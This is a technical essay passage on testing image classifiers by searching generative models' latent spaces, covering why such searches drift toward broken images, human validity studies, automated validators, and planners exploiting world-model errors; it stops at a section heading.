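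One method starts from a real photograph, adds some noise, and removes it while steering the picture toward another class. It preserves the parts least related to the original class, so a barn can become an airliner in similar surroundings. On outliers that resemble the normal classes, a detector trained on these images had an AUC of 0.885, about six points above earlier methods. Keeping the surroundings forces the detector to rely on the object, but the diffusion model still redraws the whole picture, so the detector could also be relying on artifacts.

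*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that training on outliers, whether real or generated, makes a classifier uncertain about a wide range of unfamiliar inputs, including familiar objects under changed conditions. Such training improved the detection of new classes on most benchmarks (though not on MNIST), but it reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10 percent. Accuracy on ordinary test images does not reveal this loss. For instance, Du and colleagues' detector classified 78.9 percent of normal CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 79.0 percent for a classifier trained without outliers.

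## Why a search for failures drifts toward bad outputs

In step 3 of the argument, a search for the target model's failures moves toward latent vectors on which the generator breaks down. Even without a search, broken images are overrepresented among the failures, because a classifier gets them wrong far more often than good ones. Optimization can increase their share further, either by gradually leaving the typical set or by following faults that improve the score. The size of this increase depends partly on how far the search has to go to find a failure.

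### Two early methods that stay near a starting point

Song, Shu and colleagues, who searched a conditional GAN for misclassified images, minimized a loss with three terms. Let y be the label given to the generator, t the wrong answer wanted from the classifier f, and z⁰ a random draw of m numbers from the prior. The loss is

$$-\log f(t \mid G(z,y)) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\left(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\right) - \lambda_2 \log c(y \mid G(z,y))$$

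The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The second lets each latent number move freely by up to ε from its starting value and penalizes movement beyond that. The third favours images that another classifier, c, trained along with the GAN, still assigns to the intended class.

The second term is meant to stop searches from different random starts from all ending at the same image. It also limits drift. With 100 latent numbers and ε = 0.1, moving every number 0.1 away from zero lengthens a typical vector only from 10 to about 10.8, little more than one standard deviation of vector length. But a large enough gain in the other terms can outweigh the penalty for a longer move.

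The third term is meant to preserve the label, but c can also make mistakes. If the image now shows a 4 but c still classifies it as a 9, the search counts the target's correct answer as a failure. Song, Shu and colleagues therefore showed each image to five crowd workers and took the majority answer. The workers confirmed the intended class for at least 84 percent of the images in each of three datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers and faces), so by this test up to about one in six apparent failures was spurious.

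Zhao and colleagues looked for the failure closest to a real image. If I(x) is their inverter's estimate of the latent vector behind the image x, the search tries to solve

$$\min_z \|z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(z)) \neq f(x)$$

Zhao and colleagues tried one search that gradually widens the range around I(x) and a faster one that starts with a wide range and narrows it. They also used the distance to the nearest failure to compare classifiers, and found that more accurate classifiers tended to require longer moves. A search against a better classifier therefore tends to go farther from a point where the generator is known to work.

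### The evolutionary loop

Many later tools use an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the classifier's output scores and no gradients. The version by Maryam and colleagues starts from a latent vector whose image the classifier labels correctly, and works as follows:

1. **Mutate.** The loop makes 25 variants of the vector by adding Gaussian noise multiplied by a small step size.
2. **Score.** The generator turns each variant into an image. The score is the classifier's confidence in the expected class minus its highest confidence in any other class.
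3. **Select.** The ten variants with the lowest scores survive unchanged. If the lowest score is negative, the loop returns that image as a failure and stops.
4. **Recombine and clamp.** Fifteen new vectors replace the other variants. Each combines the first part of one survivor with the rest of another and receives fresh noise. The loop then moves any number outside the range observed in training back to the nearest limit, and returns to the scoring step.

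The loop runs for at most 250 rounds. If a round does not improve the best score, the step size doubles. It returns to its initial value after an improvement.

None of these steps checks whether an image looks like a digit. In *GIFTbench*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues package the loop as a tool with a web interface. They warn that some of the failures may be invalid or show a different class, and advise users to validate the images before drawing conclusions about a classifier or retraining it.

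The choice of score can worsen this drift. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, tried two scores on GANs trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the first, the search maximizes 1 minus the classifier's highest class probability. A sensible classifier would spread its probability over many classes when shown a scribble, so this score favours scribbles over clear digits that the classifier confidently gets wrong.

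Nesmachnow and Toutouh's results for airplanes fit this concern. The first score produced 305,578 apparent failures, but the classifier gave its wrong answer a probability above one half in only 27 percent of them. The figure was 74 percent with the second score, which favours similar probabilities for the two most likely classes and a low probability for the intended one. Low confidence does not prove that an image is broken, because a classifier can also be unsure about a good picture of an airplane. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could recognize all the generated images, but they don't describe a study in which people rated them.

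Their mutations are also large. The added noise has a standard deviation of 1, the same as the prior's, and they don't mention clamping the values. If each mutation adds to the current value and affects one latent number in ten, then ten rounds of surviving mutations double the average variance. A vector of 100 numbers would grow from a length of 10 to about 14, which is about six standard deviations above the average length under the prior. If a mutation instead replaces the old number with a new draw, this drift doesn't occur.

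### Why broken images are overrepresented among failures

Suppose 1 percent of a generator's outputs are broken, and the target model fails on 60 percent of the broken images and 0.5 percent of the good ones. These numbers are assumptions, although 0.5 percent is close to the error rate of the digit classifier that Maryam and colleagues tested. Among 100,000 random images, the 1,000 broken ones cause 600 failures and the 99,000 good ones cause 495. Even before any search, then, about 55 percent of the failures are spurious because they come from broken images.

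If b is the share of outputs that are broken, q the target's failure rate on broken images and r its failure rate on good ones, the spurious share of failures is

$$\frac{bq}{bq + (1-b)r}$$

When a search raises the broken share of outputs from 1 to 20 percent, the spurious share of failures rises to 97 percent. The table shows how this result depends on the quality of the generator and the target, with q fixed at 60 percent.

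| Broken share of outputs | Spurious share if the target fails on 0.5% of good images | Spurious share if it fails on 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 55% |
| 1% | 55% | 92% |
| 20% | 97% | 99.7% |

Making the classifier ten times more accurate on good images makes the list of failures less trustworthy, because the list then contains fewer genuine failures relative to spurious ones. A generator that is good enough for one classifier may therefore not be good enough for a more accurate one. To keep the spurious share below 10 percent in the first column of results, at most about one output in 1,100 could be broken.

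Valid images of the wrong class, such as a clear 4 drawn in place of a 9, are even more likely to end up among the failures. For these images, q is close to 100 percent and rises as the classifier improves.

### How small random steps add up

Mutation can lengthen a latent vector even if the score has no preference for long vectors. The noise added in each round is independent of what came before, so the variances add. If round j adds noise of variance vⱼ to each of d coordinates, the expected squared length after k rounds is

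$$\mathbb{E}\|z_k\|^2 = d\left(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\right)$$

Maryam and colleagues' diffusion model takes a noise vector of 16,384 numbers, which typically has length 128. Its squared length averages 16,384 with a standard deviation of 181, and only one genuine draw in 100 exceeds about 16,808, which is 2.6 percent above the average. Increasing the variance of the noise by 2.6 percent therefore puts about half of all vectors past that threshold, although it makes them only 1.3 percent longer.

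*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, which proposes a rival method, applies this test to Maryam and colleagues' loop in an appendix. In the paper's experiments, the loop ran for an average of 28 rounds on ImageNet pictures and 9 on driving scenes. By the appendix's calculation, a vector was more likely than not to be past the 99th percentile in both cases. The appendix adds that the score does not penalize decoder failures, so the search can exploit bad vectors and return meaningless images as successes.

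The calculation depends on how much noise each round adds, which differs between the two papers. Maryam and colleagues multiply noise of variance 1 by the step size, so the added variance is the step size squared. In the critique, the added variance is the step size itself. Maryam and colleagues give the tool's "high" setting as a thousandth of the range of latent values and its "low" setting as a ten-thousandth, while the critique has these reversed. Maryam and colleagues measured the range over 1,000 vectors. For Gaussian noise, it would be about 10.6, so the two step sizes are roughly 0.01 and 0.001.

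The next table shows the effect of 28 rounds in which the step size never doubles.

| Step size | Extra variance if each round adds the step size squared | Extra variance if each round adds the step size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.28% (about 2% of vectors past the 99th percentile) | 28% (practically all) |
| 0.001 | 0.003% (about 1%) | 2.8% (57%) |

The critique's claim about a typical search can therefore be right or badly wrong, depending on what the program does. The tool's code is public, and reading its mutation function would settle both disagreements. Both calculations also assume that the returned vector mutated in every round, but it may have mutated less often because the ten survivors pass to the next round unchanged.

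Doubling the step size could produce substantial drift even under Maryam and colleagues' formula. Starting from 0.01, five rounds with four doublings between them add

$$0.0001 \times (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 3.4\%$$

to the variance, which is past the 2.6 percent mark. Such a run could easily occur with a very confident classifier. If its confidence in the expected class rounds to exactly 1 for every variant, the best score stays the same and the step size doubles each round until an image changes enough to affect it.

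The clamp does little to prevent this drift. If it uses the range measured over 1,000 vectors, its limits are about −5.3 and 5.3. Even with 28 percent extra variance, only about one vector in twenty would contain a number outside those limits. The critique reports that clipping quickly made the values fail a test of whether they fit a bell curve, but that would require tighter limits or much larger steps than these.

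A vector whose length is past the 99th percentile isn't necessarily bad, since one in a hundred genuine draws is that long. But a vector with 28 percent extra variance is about 24 standard deviations longer than average. The critique's example images are visibly damaged, but they don't establish that length caused the damage. In Maryam and colleagues' own tests, larger initial steps did not always harm validity, and people accepted slightly more of the diffusion images of teddy bears when the steps were larger.

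### When longer planning gives worse plans

With images, it is hard to measure whether an optimizer seeks out a model's errors, because people have to judge each result. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies a similar search in robot planning, where a simulator can check every answer. The paper uses latent world models, networks that predict how a sequence of actions will change a scene. These models represent each moment as a list of features instead of a picture. A planner looks for actions whose predicted result is closest to a goal image.

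The world model has the same role here as the generator in a test, because the search varies its inputs and relies on its outputs. Although a planner wants success and a tester wants failure, both can be misled by an error that improves the score. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed.

The main planner, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. It then fits a new sampling distribution to those 30 and repeats, normally for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round.

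The effect was strongest for the world model DINO-WM on the Wall task, in which an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In all 61 cases where the two plans could be compared, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

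Some action sequences score well because they work, and others only because the model underestimates their cost. As the search continues, it increasingly selects for the second kind. At round 10, an average of 85 percent of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20, only 44 percent did.

The size of the effect varied between tasks. With another world model, LeWM, the success rate fell only from 0.68 to 0.64 on moving a cube with a robot arm, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on a second two-room task. Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14 and 68 percent of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8 percent, and two lost none. A long search therefore creates an opportunity to exploit errors only if the model has errors that the search can reach.

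Tian and colleagues traced the errors on Wall to faulty training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the video frames but only one in the recorded positions. The model therefore underestimated how far an action would move the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success from 0.39 to 0.82 and cut the share of lost problems from 52 to 5 percent. Fine-tuning on the original positions helped very little, so the improvement came from the correction rather than the extra training.

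Clipping actions to the range in the training data, which resembles clamping latent vectors, helped only partly. On the Wall task, it raised success to 0.52, but the planner still lost 37 percent of the problems it had solved. On the cube task, only 3 percent of actions were outside the range before clipping. Clipping them left the loss rate at 16 percent and slightly reduced success. The planner had combined individually ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly, much as a latent vector can have ordinary coordinates that form an unusual pattern.

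The model's predictions did not reveal which plans would fail. Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores by their AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on the cube task. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46. The predicted final state looked realistic whether or not the plan worked, because the planner had optimized it to look like the goal.

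### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Tian and colleagues' remedy, the round-trip check, tests whether a plan's actions agree with the states that the model predicts for them. A small network g looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates the action that would lead from one to the other. The planner then adds a penalty for any mismatch to the predicted cost:

$$\tilde{c}(a) = \hat{c}(a) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left\| g(\hat{z}_t, \hat{z}_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\right\|^2$$

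Here ĉ is the original predicted cost, the ẑ are predicted states, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The world models predict one state for each block of five actions. H is the number of blocks, and s(aₜ) is the sum of the actions in a block.

The check uses the sum of the actions because the two states do not determine the individual actions. Moving two units and then one can lead to the same place as moving one and then two. On the two-room task, a network that estimated the sum reached an R² of 0.96, while one that estimated the separate actions reached −0.04, no better than always guessing the average.

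The table gives the success rate after 30 rounds of planning.

| Method | Wall | Cube | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard planner | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| With clipped actions | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Stopped at its best round | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| With the round-trip check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The check doesn't change the world model and added only 0.2 to 3.1 percent to planning time. It also did better than stopping the standard planner at its best round, so it must have led the search to plans the standard planner had not found. With another planner and a third world model, it raised success on Wall from 0.56 to 0.94.

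The benefit was smaller when the agent could replan after carrying out its first plan. In that setting, success rose from 0.70 to 0.81 on the cube task but only from 0.88 to 0.89 on Wall, where each search already stopped after ten rounds. The check brought no significant gain for planners that rarely lost solved problems, and success sometimes fell, in one case from 0.67 to 0.52. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring how often a planner loses problems it has solved.

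A longer search can also make the check less effective. On Wall, success with the check fell from 0.76 after 30 rounds to 0.65 after 60, still far above the standard planner's 0.28. Another learned network computes the penalty from the world model's predictions, so a planner that keeps optimizing can exploit errors in both. Song, Shu and colleagues' auxiliary classifier has a similar weakness.

### A search that found failures nearby

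Some searches succeed without moving far from where they start. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) attacked two detectors trained to distinguish real photographs from images made by Stable Diffusion. The detectors initially classified the images as generated. The researchers kept the prompt and generator fixed and used gradient descent to adjust only the starting noise until the detector classified the image as real. They found six successful images for each of 1,000 prompts, and many searches needed only about ten steps.

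Zhou and colleagues inspected the images and judged them coherent and faithful to their prompts. They also compared the successful noise vectors with ordinary ones in a t-SNE plot, where the two appeared mixed together. This mixing is evidence against step 3, since it suggests the search found failures without leaving the region of ordinary noise.

A t-SNE plot arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions, keeping close neighbours together as far as possible. It can reveal large, well-separated groups, so the mixing suggests that the successful vectors did not all move far in one direction. But it is poorly suited to detecting the smaller departures that matter here, because the method sets a separate distance scale for each point. This largely hides that a slightly long vector is farther from all the others.

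A t-SNE plot can also miss a shift common to all the successful vectors. Adding 0.05 to each of Stable Diffusion's 16,384 noise values would give a vector an average that the prior practically never produces, but would add only 41 to the squared distance between the shifted vector and an ordinary one. Those squared distances average 32,768 and vary by about 362 from pair to pair, so a plot made directly from the noise would hardly change. Comparing the vectors' lengths, averages and spatial patterns with those of draws from the prior would be a much stronger test.

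Retraining gives better evidence that the images were useful. When Zhou and colleagues added the images, labelled as generated, to a detector's training data, its average accuracy across eight generators rose from 79.2 to 94.6 percent. Training on images with altered pixels gave at most 83.5 percent. If most of the images had been badly broken, they would probably not have helped the detector recognize normal output from other generators.

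This task also avoids a difficulty that arises with digit classifiers, where the correct label can change during the search. Every output of Stable Diffusion is a generated image, whatever it shows, so a detector that calls a distorted picture a real photograph has still made a mistake.

The search became harder once the detector improved. In a test on 100 prompts, 75 percent of searches against the original detector succeeded, and searches took 44 steps on average. Against the best retrained detector, only 25 percent succeeded, and the average rose to 161 steps. Zhou and colleagues did not report whether image quality suffered in these longer searches, where drift would be most likely to appear.

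## Whether the failures found are real

Maryam and colleagues ran their evolutionary loop on five tasks with three kinds of generator, then had people check whether the images it reported as failures were valid and still showed the intended class. With the larger of the two step sizes, 1,104 of 1,108 searches ended in a reported failure. People confirmed 363 of these, or 33 percent.

### How people judged the images

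The tasks were handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes (teddy bears and pizzas). For each task, Maryam and colleagues made 100 starting images with each of a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model. They started searches only from images the classifier labelled correctly, then paid 364 crowd workers to judge the failures. Two workers saw each image and either chose a class or marked the image as outside the task's domain. Every survey included a question with an obvious answer to catch careless replies.

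An image counted as valid only if both workers gave it a class. Maryam and colleagues say they excluded disagreements, but their validity percentages are shares of all failures, so a disputed image lowers the result as much as an invalid one. Riccio and Tonella used a similar survey but removed disputed images before calculating. For one tool on ImageNet, their workers agreed on only 10 of 20 images and accepted 6 of those 10, which is 60 percent by their method but would be 30 percent as a share of all 20.

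The validity test was also easier to pass on ImageNet than on digits. ImageNet has too many classes to list them all, so the workers chose from a short list that included "another real-world object". Any recognizable object therefore counted as valid, whereas a digit image had to look like a digit.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* lets raters answer "unsure" and reports how often they do, which separates ambiguous images from disagreement among raters. Raters also judge how realistic each image is, because a cartoon-like picture is arguably not a valid test even if people can name the object. This standard is stricter than Riccio and Tonella's definition of validity.

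### From reported failures to confirmed ones

Each table cell gives the number of failures reported at the larger step size, then how many of them were valid, then how many of the valid ones still showed the intended class.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| House numbers | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
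| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

A success rate near 100 percent is a poor way to rank these methods. On CIFAR-10, every search with every generator ended in a failure, so the rate makes the three look equally good. But people confirmed 43 percent of the diffusion model's failures and only 7 percent of the GAN's. (The paper's text says that the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times as many labels here, but 32 is the difference between 37 and 5. The ratio is about seven.)

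When nearly every search succeeds, the number of failures depends only on how many starting images the classifier had labelled correctly, so counting failures instead of taking the rate does not help. The GAN produced 99 pizza failures and the diffusion model 73, yet the diffusion model had more confirmed failures, 63 against 44.

The speed of the search can be just as misleading. On handwritten digits, the diffusion model needed an average of 27 rounds to reach a failure, the VAE 63 and the GAN 107. The faster a model reached failures, the fewer confirmed failures it produced, and the same was true on house numbers. A generator whose images degrade easily would produce this pattern, because the search would soon reach an image that the classifier gets wrong.

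The share of failures that people confirm is more informative, but it should also be reported with the number of usable starting points. People confirmed 64 percent of the VAE's teddy bear failures, the highest share for that class, but only 14 of its 100 starting images were usable. A tester would therefore get nine genuine failures from 100 attempts, compared with 46 from the diffusion model.

### Larger steps did not always give worse images

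If searches fail by moving too far, larger steps should make the images worse. The totals give this some support. The smaller step size produced 715 reported failures, of which people confirmed 271, or 38 percent. The larger step size, ten times the smaller, produced 389 more reported failures but only 92 more confirmed ones.

For house numbers made by the diffusion model, larger steps raised reported failures from 66 to 95 but cut confirmed failures from 15 to 4. A tester who looked only at reported failures would have chosen the worse setting.

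The valid share, though, fell in eight of the 15 combinations of task and generator and rose in the other seven. It rose for teddy bears with all three generators: from 79 to 100 percent for the VAE, from 74 to 84 percent for the GAN and from 92 to 94 percent for the diffusion model. This is one of the fairest comparisons, because nearly all the teddy bear searches succeeded at both step sizes. On handwritten digits, the GAN's smaller steps produced only eight failures, so the two percentages describe very different sets of images. The teddy bear increases are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no evidence of the expected decline.

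Maryam and colleagues suggest that class labels, text prompts and the limits on each latent number kept the images within the domain. Another possible reason is that the initial step size is a poor measure of how far a search travels. The loop can double its step, and searches with larger steps stop sooner. For teddy bears, the GAN needed 26 rounds with larger steps instead of 98.

### Why these counts cannot settle what the edge contributes

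Maryam and colleagues report no lengths, averages or other statistics for the final latent vectors, so an invalid image might have come from a vector outside the typical set or from one within it that the generator handles badly.

The workers also judged only the failures, not the starting images. Suppose a quarter of a generator's images are unrecognizable before any search begins. The classifier will label some of these "correctly" by luck, and they will serve as starting points. Without ratings for the starting images, we can't tell how much the search degraded them.

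Stable Diffusion has a guidance setting that controls how closely an image follows its prompt. Maryam and colleagues set it to 3.5 to make the starting images and 1.4 during the search, so the generator followed the prompt more loosely during the search. Even an unchanged noise vector would give a different picture at the lower setting, so some images may have lost their class because of the setting rather than the changes to the noise.

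Label drift, in which a valid image comes to show another class, accounts for a large share of the reported failures that went unconfirmed. Of the 741 unconfirmed failures at the larger step size, 417 were invalid or disputed, and 324 were valid images that no longer showed the intended class. In the GAN's teddy bear search, an extreme case, 48 of the 71 valid images showed something other than a teddy bear. Turning the object into something else is an effective way to improve the search's score, and it doesn't require an unusual latent vector.

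A study could separate these causes by rating the starting images, recording the statistics of every latent vector, and comparing the final images from typical and atypical vectors. Merabishvili and colleagues test truncation as a remedy, and they at least change the latent space deliberately and measure both validity and the number of faults found.

### Which tools produce invalid images

Riccio and Tonella compared five test generators of three kinds. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels. Sinvad changes a generative model's latent vector, and Feature Perturbations changes the values inside such a model's early layers. DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector drawing, moves its control points and turns the result back into pixels. Each tool produced 100 images per digit task, always starting from a 5, and 20 for ImageNet, always starting from a pizza. A group of 220 crowd workers judged the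 images.

Almost all the handwritten digits that Sinvad and Feature Perturbations generated were valid, though often of the wrong class. The tools differed more clearly on the harder tasks. The table leaves out disputed images, and its label columns give shares of the valid images.

| Tool | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
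| DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | not applicable | not applicable |

No kind of tool was reliable in every case. DeepXplore sometimes brightened or darkened a picture until almost nothing remained of it. DeepJanus worked well on handwriting but badly on house numbers, because its drawings cannot represent their backgrounds and colours. Sinvad produced convincing house numbers, but nine in ten no longer showed the original 5.

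The comparison between Sinvad and Feature Perturbations on ImageNet comes closest to testing whether generators fail at the edges of their input distribution. Both tools used BigGAN, but Feature Perturbations keeps the values it changes within the range observed in training, while Sinvad has no such limit. Riccio and Tonella think the lack of a limit probably explains Sinvad's incoherent images. However, the two tools also change different parts of the network, and Sinvad's 60 percent is based on only ten undisputed images.

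Riccio and Tonella also mention that in their earlier study of DeepJanus, images that fooled a high-quality classifier were more likely to be invalid than images that fooled a poor one. This fits the calculation in the previous section.

### Invalid tests and coverage scores

Invalid images can also distort measures of how thorough a test is. Programmers often measure the share of a program's code that their tests run, and some testers of neural networks use an analogous score called neuron coverage. For a set of tests T, it is

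$$\text{coverage}(T) = \frac{\text{number of neurons that exceed a threshold on at least one test in } T}{\text{total number of neurons}}$$

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, applied three pixel-based testing tools to eight classifiers of digits and house numbers. An automatic check judged 42 percent of the tools' tests invalid on average. In one example, 100 valid tests from DeepXplore activated 36 of the 52 neurons in LeNet-1, and adding 100 invalid tests raised the number to 42. The invalid tests improved the coverage score even though they revealed little about how the network handles real digits.

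Invalid tests matched or beat valid ones in 72 percent of the comparisons across classifiers, tools and four coverage measures. This figure overstates the effect because one of the three tools, DeepConcolic, produced no valid tests, so its third of the comparisons automatically favored the invalid tests. For the other two tools, the share is about 59 percent.

No people checked these images, and the results depended on which model was used. When Dola and colleagues replaced their VAE with another generative model, PixelCNN++, it rejected all of DLFuzz's handwritten digits, while the VAE had rejected fewer than half.

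### Validators that measure familiarity

Dola and colleagues' check, later named DAIV, trains a VAE on the same images as the classifier. If the VAE reconstructs a test image poorly, the image is probably unlike the training data. DAIV sets the threshold for poor reconstruction where it best separates the training domain from a collection of unrelated images, such as pictures of clothing when the classifier was trained on digits.

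SelfOracle, developed for self-driving cars, needs no unrelated images. It fits a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors E of normal images and places the threshold τ far out in the tail. Riccio and Tonella chose

$$\Pr[E > \tau] = 0.0001$$

so that it would reject only about one normal image in 10,000.

They then compared both validators with people, who agreed with the automatic verdict on 78 percent of images on average. But the validators erred on the images that matter most for a search through a generator. People agreed that 26 of the images from Sinvad and Feature Perturbations were invalid, and by Riccio and Tonella's counts, DAIV and SelfOracle each accepted all 26.

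The validators scored well on these tools only because most of the images were valid. On ImageNet, both accepted every image from every tool and still averaged 87 percent accuracy. Riccio and Tonella argue that they accepted everything because a VAE trained on varied photographs learns to rebuild small features such as textures and edges, which it can combine into almost any picture. A generator trained on similar photographs also produces familiar textures and edges, even when the whole picture makes no sense.

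The opposite error, rejecting a valid image, is serious because many testers are looking for unusual but recognizable images. A classifier is likely to fail on inputs that were poorly represented in its training data. A validator trained on the same data may reject those inputs for the same reason, removing the failures that the search was meant to find.

This happened with DLFuzz's handwritten digits, which had faint noise on the background where MNIST has pure black. People accepted all 99 undisputed images, and nearly all still showed a 5, but DAIV rejected 59 of them. SelfOracle, which had a more lenient threshold, accepted all 99. Both validators rejected all 46 of DeepJanus's house numbers that people could read, which were black-and-white digits unlike anything in the training photographs. Few of these would have been useful tests, because only 9 percent of the valid ones kept their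 label.

The 42 percent that Dola and colleagues report is the share of tests that a VAE classified as unlike its training data. Given these errors, people would probably have accepted many of those tests. Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's search objective, which produced 5.6 times as many valid digits. But the same VAE was used to guide the search and to check the results, so the gain may partly reflect images that merely score well on that VAE.

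### Validators that learn from people

Newer validators train on human judgments. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) presents HiL-TV, which decides whether an altered image is an acceptable version of its original. It computes 13 measures of similarity between the two, from simple pixel differences to comparisons of the features a trained network extracts. A small classifier, trained on an initial set of human labels, learns which combinations of these measures indicate a valid change.

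The rest of the process is active learning, which directs human labeling to the pairs that most need it. HiL-TV keeps the classifier's label for every pair on which its confidence exceeds a chosen threshold. A person labels a batch of the remaining pairs, the classifier retrains, and the cycle repeats until no pairs are left.

Ghobari and colleagues tested HiL-TV on 6,493 photographs of power-grid equipment to which a diffusion model had added rain, fog or snow, and on 1,574 altered CIFAR-10 images. It averaged 97 percent accuracy when given the same number of human labels as two older methods. The next table shows how much labelling it took to reach particular levels of accuracy.

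| Images | Accuracy over the whole set | Share labelled by people | Accuracy on the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 96% | 19.5% | 95% |
| Power grid | 99% | 43% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 48.8% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 82.1% | 94% |

The last column follows from the others, because overall accuracy includes the images people labelled, and the experiment treated those labels as always correct. On CIFAR-10, people had to label most of the collection to reach 99 percent.

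VAE reconstruction error, one of the 13 measures, had almost no correlation with the human verdicts (0.02 on the power-grid images and −0.09 on CIFAR-10). Ghobari and colleagues suspect that the VAE's design did not suit the power-grid images. The best single measure on those images compared features from a trained network and had a correlation of 0.78.

HiL-TV is harder to apply to a search through a generator because it needs a trustworthy original for comparison. The starting image often comes from the generator itself and may already be faulty. A search can also end with a good image that is far from the starting one, and similarity measures would tend to penalize it.

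In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) do not use the original. They retrained the final layers of VGG16, a network already trained on ImageNet photographs, to predict whether people would call an image valid. The training images came from Riccio and Tonella's five tools, with an enlarged ImageNet set that 96 more people had judged. For comparison, they also tested two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, giving them a written definition of validity but no examples. The table shows how often each validator agreed with people on images it had not been trained on.

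| Validator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |

DeepNaqqal needs few labels. Training it on a tenth of the images lowered its performance by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points. It also mostly avoids rejecting valid images because of a noisy background. When DeepXplore's digits were left out of training, it still classified 84 percent of them correctly, compared with 11 percent for DAIV.

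DeepNaqqal's advantage is much smaller on images from latent search. On Sinvad's ImageNet pictures, it was 86 percent accurate when its training data included other Sinvad images and 77 percent, the same as DAIV, when it did not. On Sinvad's house numbers, it scored 83 percent without Sinvad images in training. People had accepted 67 of the 74 undisputed house-number images, so a validator that accepted everything would have scored 91 percent. A less accurate validator could still be more useful if it caught some of the seven invalid images, but Maryam and colleagues report only overall accuracy. A tester with a new latent search tool would therefore benefit from having people label some of its images first.

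Like DAIV and SelfOracle, DeepNaqqal tests validity without checking the label, so it would accept a clear 4 that was meant to be a 9. Even a perfect filter of this kind would have left 687 of the benchmark's 1,104 failures at the larger step size, and 47 percent of those 687 showed the wrong class.

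## Keeping the search where the generator works

A tester can try to prevent spurious failures by restricting which latent vectors the search may use. A good restriction excludes vectors that give broken images and keeps those that reveal real mistakes in the target model. The usual restrictions apply to single coordinates, to the vector's length or to its other statistics, but all of them let through some vectors that give broken images. Some researchers constrain the images instead, or search over something other than the latent vector.

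### Boxes

A box is the coordinate-range rule described earlier. It reliably excludes single extreme values, but in high dimensions it excludes little else.

ATLAS, by Gibson and colleagues, still uses boxes. It draws candidates uniformly from a bounded input space and fits a model that predicts how badly the target fails at each point. It then samples inside smaller cubes, placed where the model predicts failures or a border between failing and passing. In 100 dimensions, even a cube with 1 percent of the box's volume has sides about 95 percent as long as the box's, so sampling inside it is not very local. Uniform draws from a wide box also lie much farther from the origin than Gaussian draws, so a search of this kind through a Gaussian latent space would start outside the Gaussian's typical set.

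Gibson and colleagues define the set they want to recover as every input whose failure score reaches a threshold φ:

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : f_{\text{adv}}(x) \ge \phi\}$$

The definition doesn't require inputs to be valid, so a misclassified scribble belongs to the set as much as a misclassified clear digit does. ATLAS also deliberately samples the interior of the set, where failure scores are highest. On mathematical test functions, Gibson and colleagues measure how much of the set the search finds, how widely the points spread and how high the scores go. A search in a region of broken images could do well on all three measures, so a test on images also needs people to rate the images it returns.

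### Penalties on length, moments and frequencies

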